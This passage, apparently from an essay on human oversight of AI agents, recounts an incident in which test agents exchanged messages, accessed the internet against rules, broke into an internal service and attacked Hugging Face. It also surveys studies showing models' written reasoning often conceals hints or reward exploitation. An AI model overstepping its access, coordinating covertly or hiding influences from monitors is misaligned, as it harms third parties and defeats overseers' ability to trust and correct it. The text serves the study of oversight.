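Lemkin at least knew that something had gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in internal tests of their computer-security skills, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

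| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert went off; staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had broken into an internal service and took it offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
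| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably connected with the attack |

The last step depended partly on the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked the company to cancel some login credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

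Much of the information existed well before anyone put it together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The staff who answered the alert of 27 June had correctly identified the test and knew that agents were leaving messages for one another, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about those messages or understand why they mattered. Feedback failed inside the organization as well as on the screen. OpenAI admits that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response, though they are easier to pick out now than they were among all the other activity.

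### Can an agent's own account serve as feedback?

OpenAI's planned improvements include closer monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This reasoning is an attractive source of feedback because it is in ordinary language and comes before the action.

Norman wanted automation to comment on its work as a first officer might, and agents now do so all the time. In his example, though, the first officer had felt the control wheel move and was commenting on that. A model generates an explanation the same way as the rest of its text, and the explanation may leave out whatever actually led to the answer.

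Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a statement that a professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

A study by Chen and colleagues, published by Anthropic in 2025, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, as cited in Young (2026). Young's paper, *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. In about 10,300 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the models disclosed it 70 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 to 90 percent.

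The improvement is smaller than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its score rose from 39 to 75 percent. Young's possible explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he counted disclosures more generously. When he judged the same cases by a second method, the overall average was 83 percent instead of 70. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for judging how far a user should trust an explanation.

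The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contained the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to disclose pressure to agree with an expert or with their own earlier answers. Such pressure is also common in everyday use, such as when a user states an opinion before asking a question.

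Users who read only the final answer learn much less. Using a rougher count of keywords, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognized. The difference may also arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning, regardless of content.

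The problem also occurs without artificial hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and finding a different argument each time. Models that reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely reliable.

Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it is incomplete. This seems right, provided the monitor treats an admission differently from silence. Suppose an improper influence affects one answer in ten, and the model never admits to an influence that wasn't there. An admission then proves that the answer was influenced. If the model discloses 70 percent of such influences, the chance that an answer without an admission was influenced falls from 10 percent to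 about 3 percent. If it discloses only 25 percent, the chance falls to just under 8 percent, so the monitor learns very little from silence. In one part of the Anthropic study, silence was almost worthless as evidence, because models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Lemkin's agent made a claim about a database rather than about its own reasons, so he could test the claim directly.

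### Logs, checks and people who feel sure

The shop owner could get evidence of the agent's work from three places:

| Source | What she might learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | "All prices updated" | The model can produce this sentence whether or not it is true |
| A log kept by the software that runs the tools | The website accepted 200 price changes | Some of the new prices may be wrong |
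| A comparison of the website with her price list | 188 prices match and 12 don't | Anything else the agent changed |

A log is much better evidence than the agent's message if separate software writes it. But it records commands and replies, and a successful command can still have the wrong result. At Three Mile Island, the signal to close the valve was sent, but the valve stayed open. The comparison checks the result itself, but only the part she thought to compare. If she asks the same agent to make the comparison, it may repeat the same misunderstanding, as the two position displays on *Royal Majesty* agreed on a wrong position because they shared a source.

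Users also may not have time to read long logs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, and point to the evidence so that the user can check it. A monitor like this could search the log for the user, who would still judge what it found.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. It put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had met according to its records. Twelve new participants used the display to judge finished tasks, half of which had wrong results.

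| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. People found errors faster, but those who missed an error were more certain that there wasn't one. The check marks may be part of the reason. The display showed a green mark even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, which made a self-report look like an independent test. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few participants.

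Checks that really run separately can also produce false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in another third, and had a silent fault that the checks didn't cover in the rest. The instructions had warned participants that the checks tested only basic functions.

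One silent fault was in a program that added up a customer's bill. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. With some invented figures, it is easy to see why an ordinary test wouldn't reveal this:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $100 | $100 | $100 |
| A charge of $100 and a cancelled charge of $40 | $100 | $100 |
| A charge of $100 and a refund of $100 | $0 | $100 |

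Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results, although in 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, for instance by running an example or asking the agent to review its code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the fault. In five of those 35 cases, they didn't recognize what the evidence meant.

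When people missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their confidence was nearly as high as when they had fixed one, so asking users whether they are sure is a poor way to find out whether they have checked properly. The time they spent was a better guide, at about 11 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 6 on those where they didn't. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they resolved it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Programming skill seemed to help, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

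Visible failures make people more cautious, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people using an agent that usually works will keep losing the caution they gain from its failures.

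These tasks were small, and researchers had planted the faults. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, complain that most research on AI oversight consists of artificial exercises like these or general arguments, and that little of it shows what people do at work. A programmer responsible for a real billing system would have more reason to test refunds, but also far more code to read.

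### Where the comparison with an autopilot fails

An autopilot has a fixed list of modes. The list may be long, as on the MD-11, but somebody wrote the rules and researchers could count them. Claude Code's permission modes are similar. An analyst could use Rushby's method to search every path through them, and would soon find the keys that either leave plan mode or approve the plan.

An AI assistant may offer a few named modes, but the model behind them has no fixed list of states. Its behaviour depends on all the text it has received, and changing one sentence can change what it does. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word sequences, and real conversations are far longer. Nobody can label every possible conversation or teach users what the model will do in each one.

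An agent's goal is also less definite than an autopilot's. When a pilot selects 5,000 feet, the display can show that number. In the aquarium task, the agent had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, because residents could claim a different price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that it consistently assumed they did not, but consistently assumed the opposite for another Seattle museum. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, while the museum's showed all its prices on one page. A user who saw only the total would not know that the agent had made an assumption about residency.

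A designer can still turn the most important instructions into real modes. "Don't change the database" can become a setting that the software enforces and the screen displays, so compliance no longer depends on how the model interprets a sentence. This works for actions somebody has thought to forbid. For an assumption, such as where the family lives, a list of the agent's assumptions is the closest thing to a mode label, but several people who tried the display with such a list worried about what it had left out.
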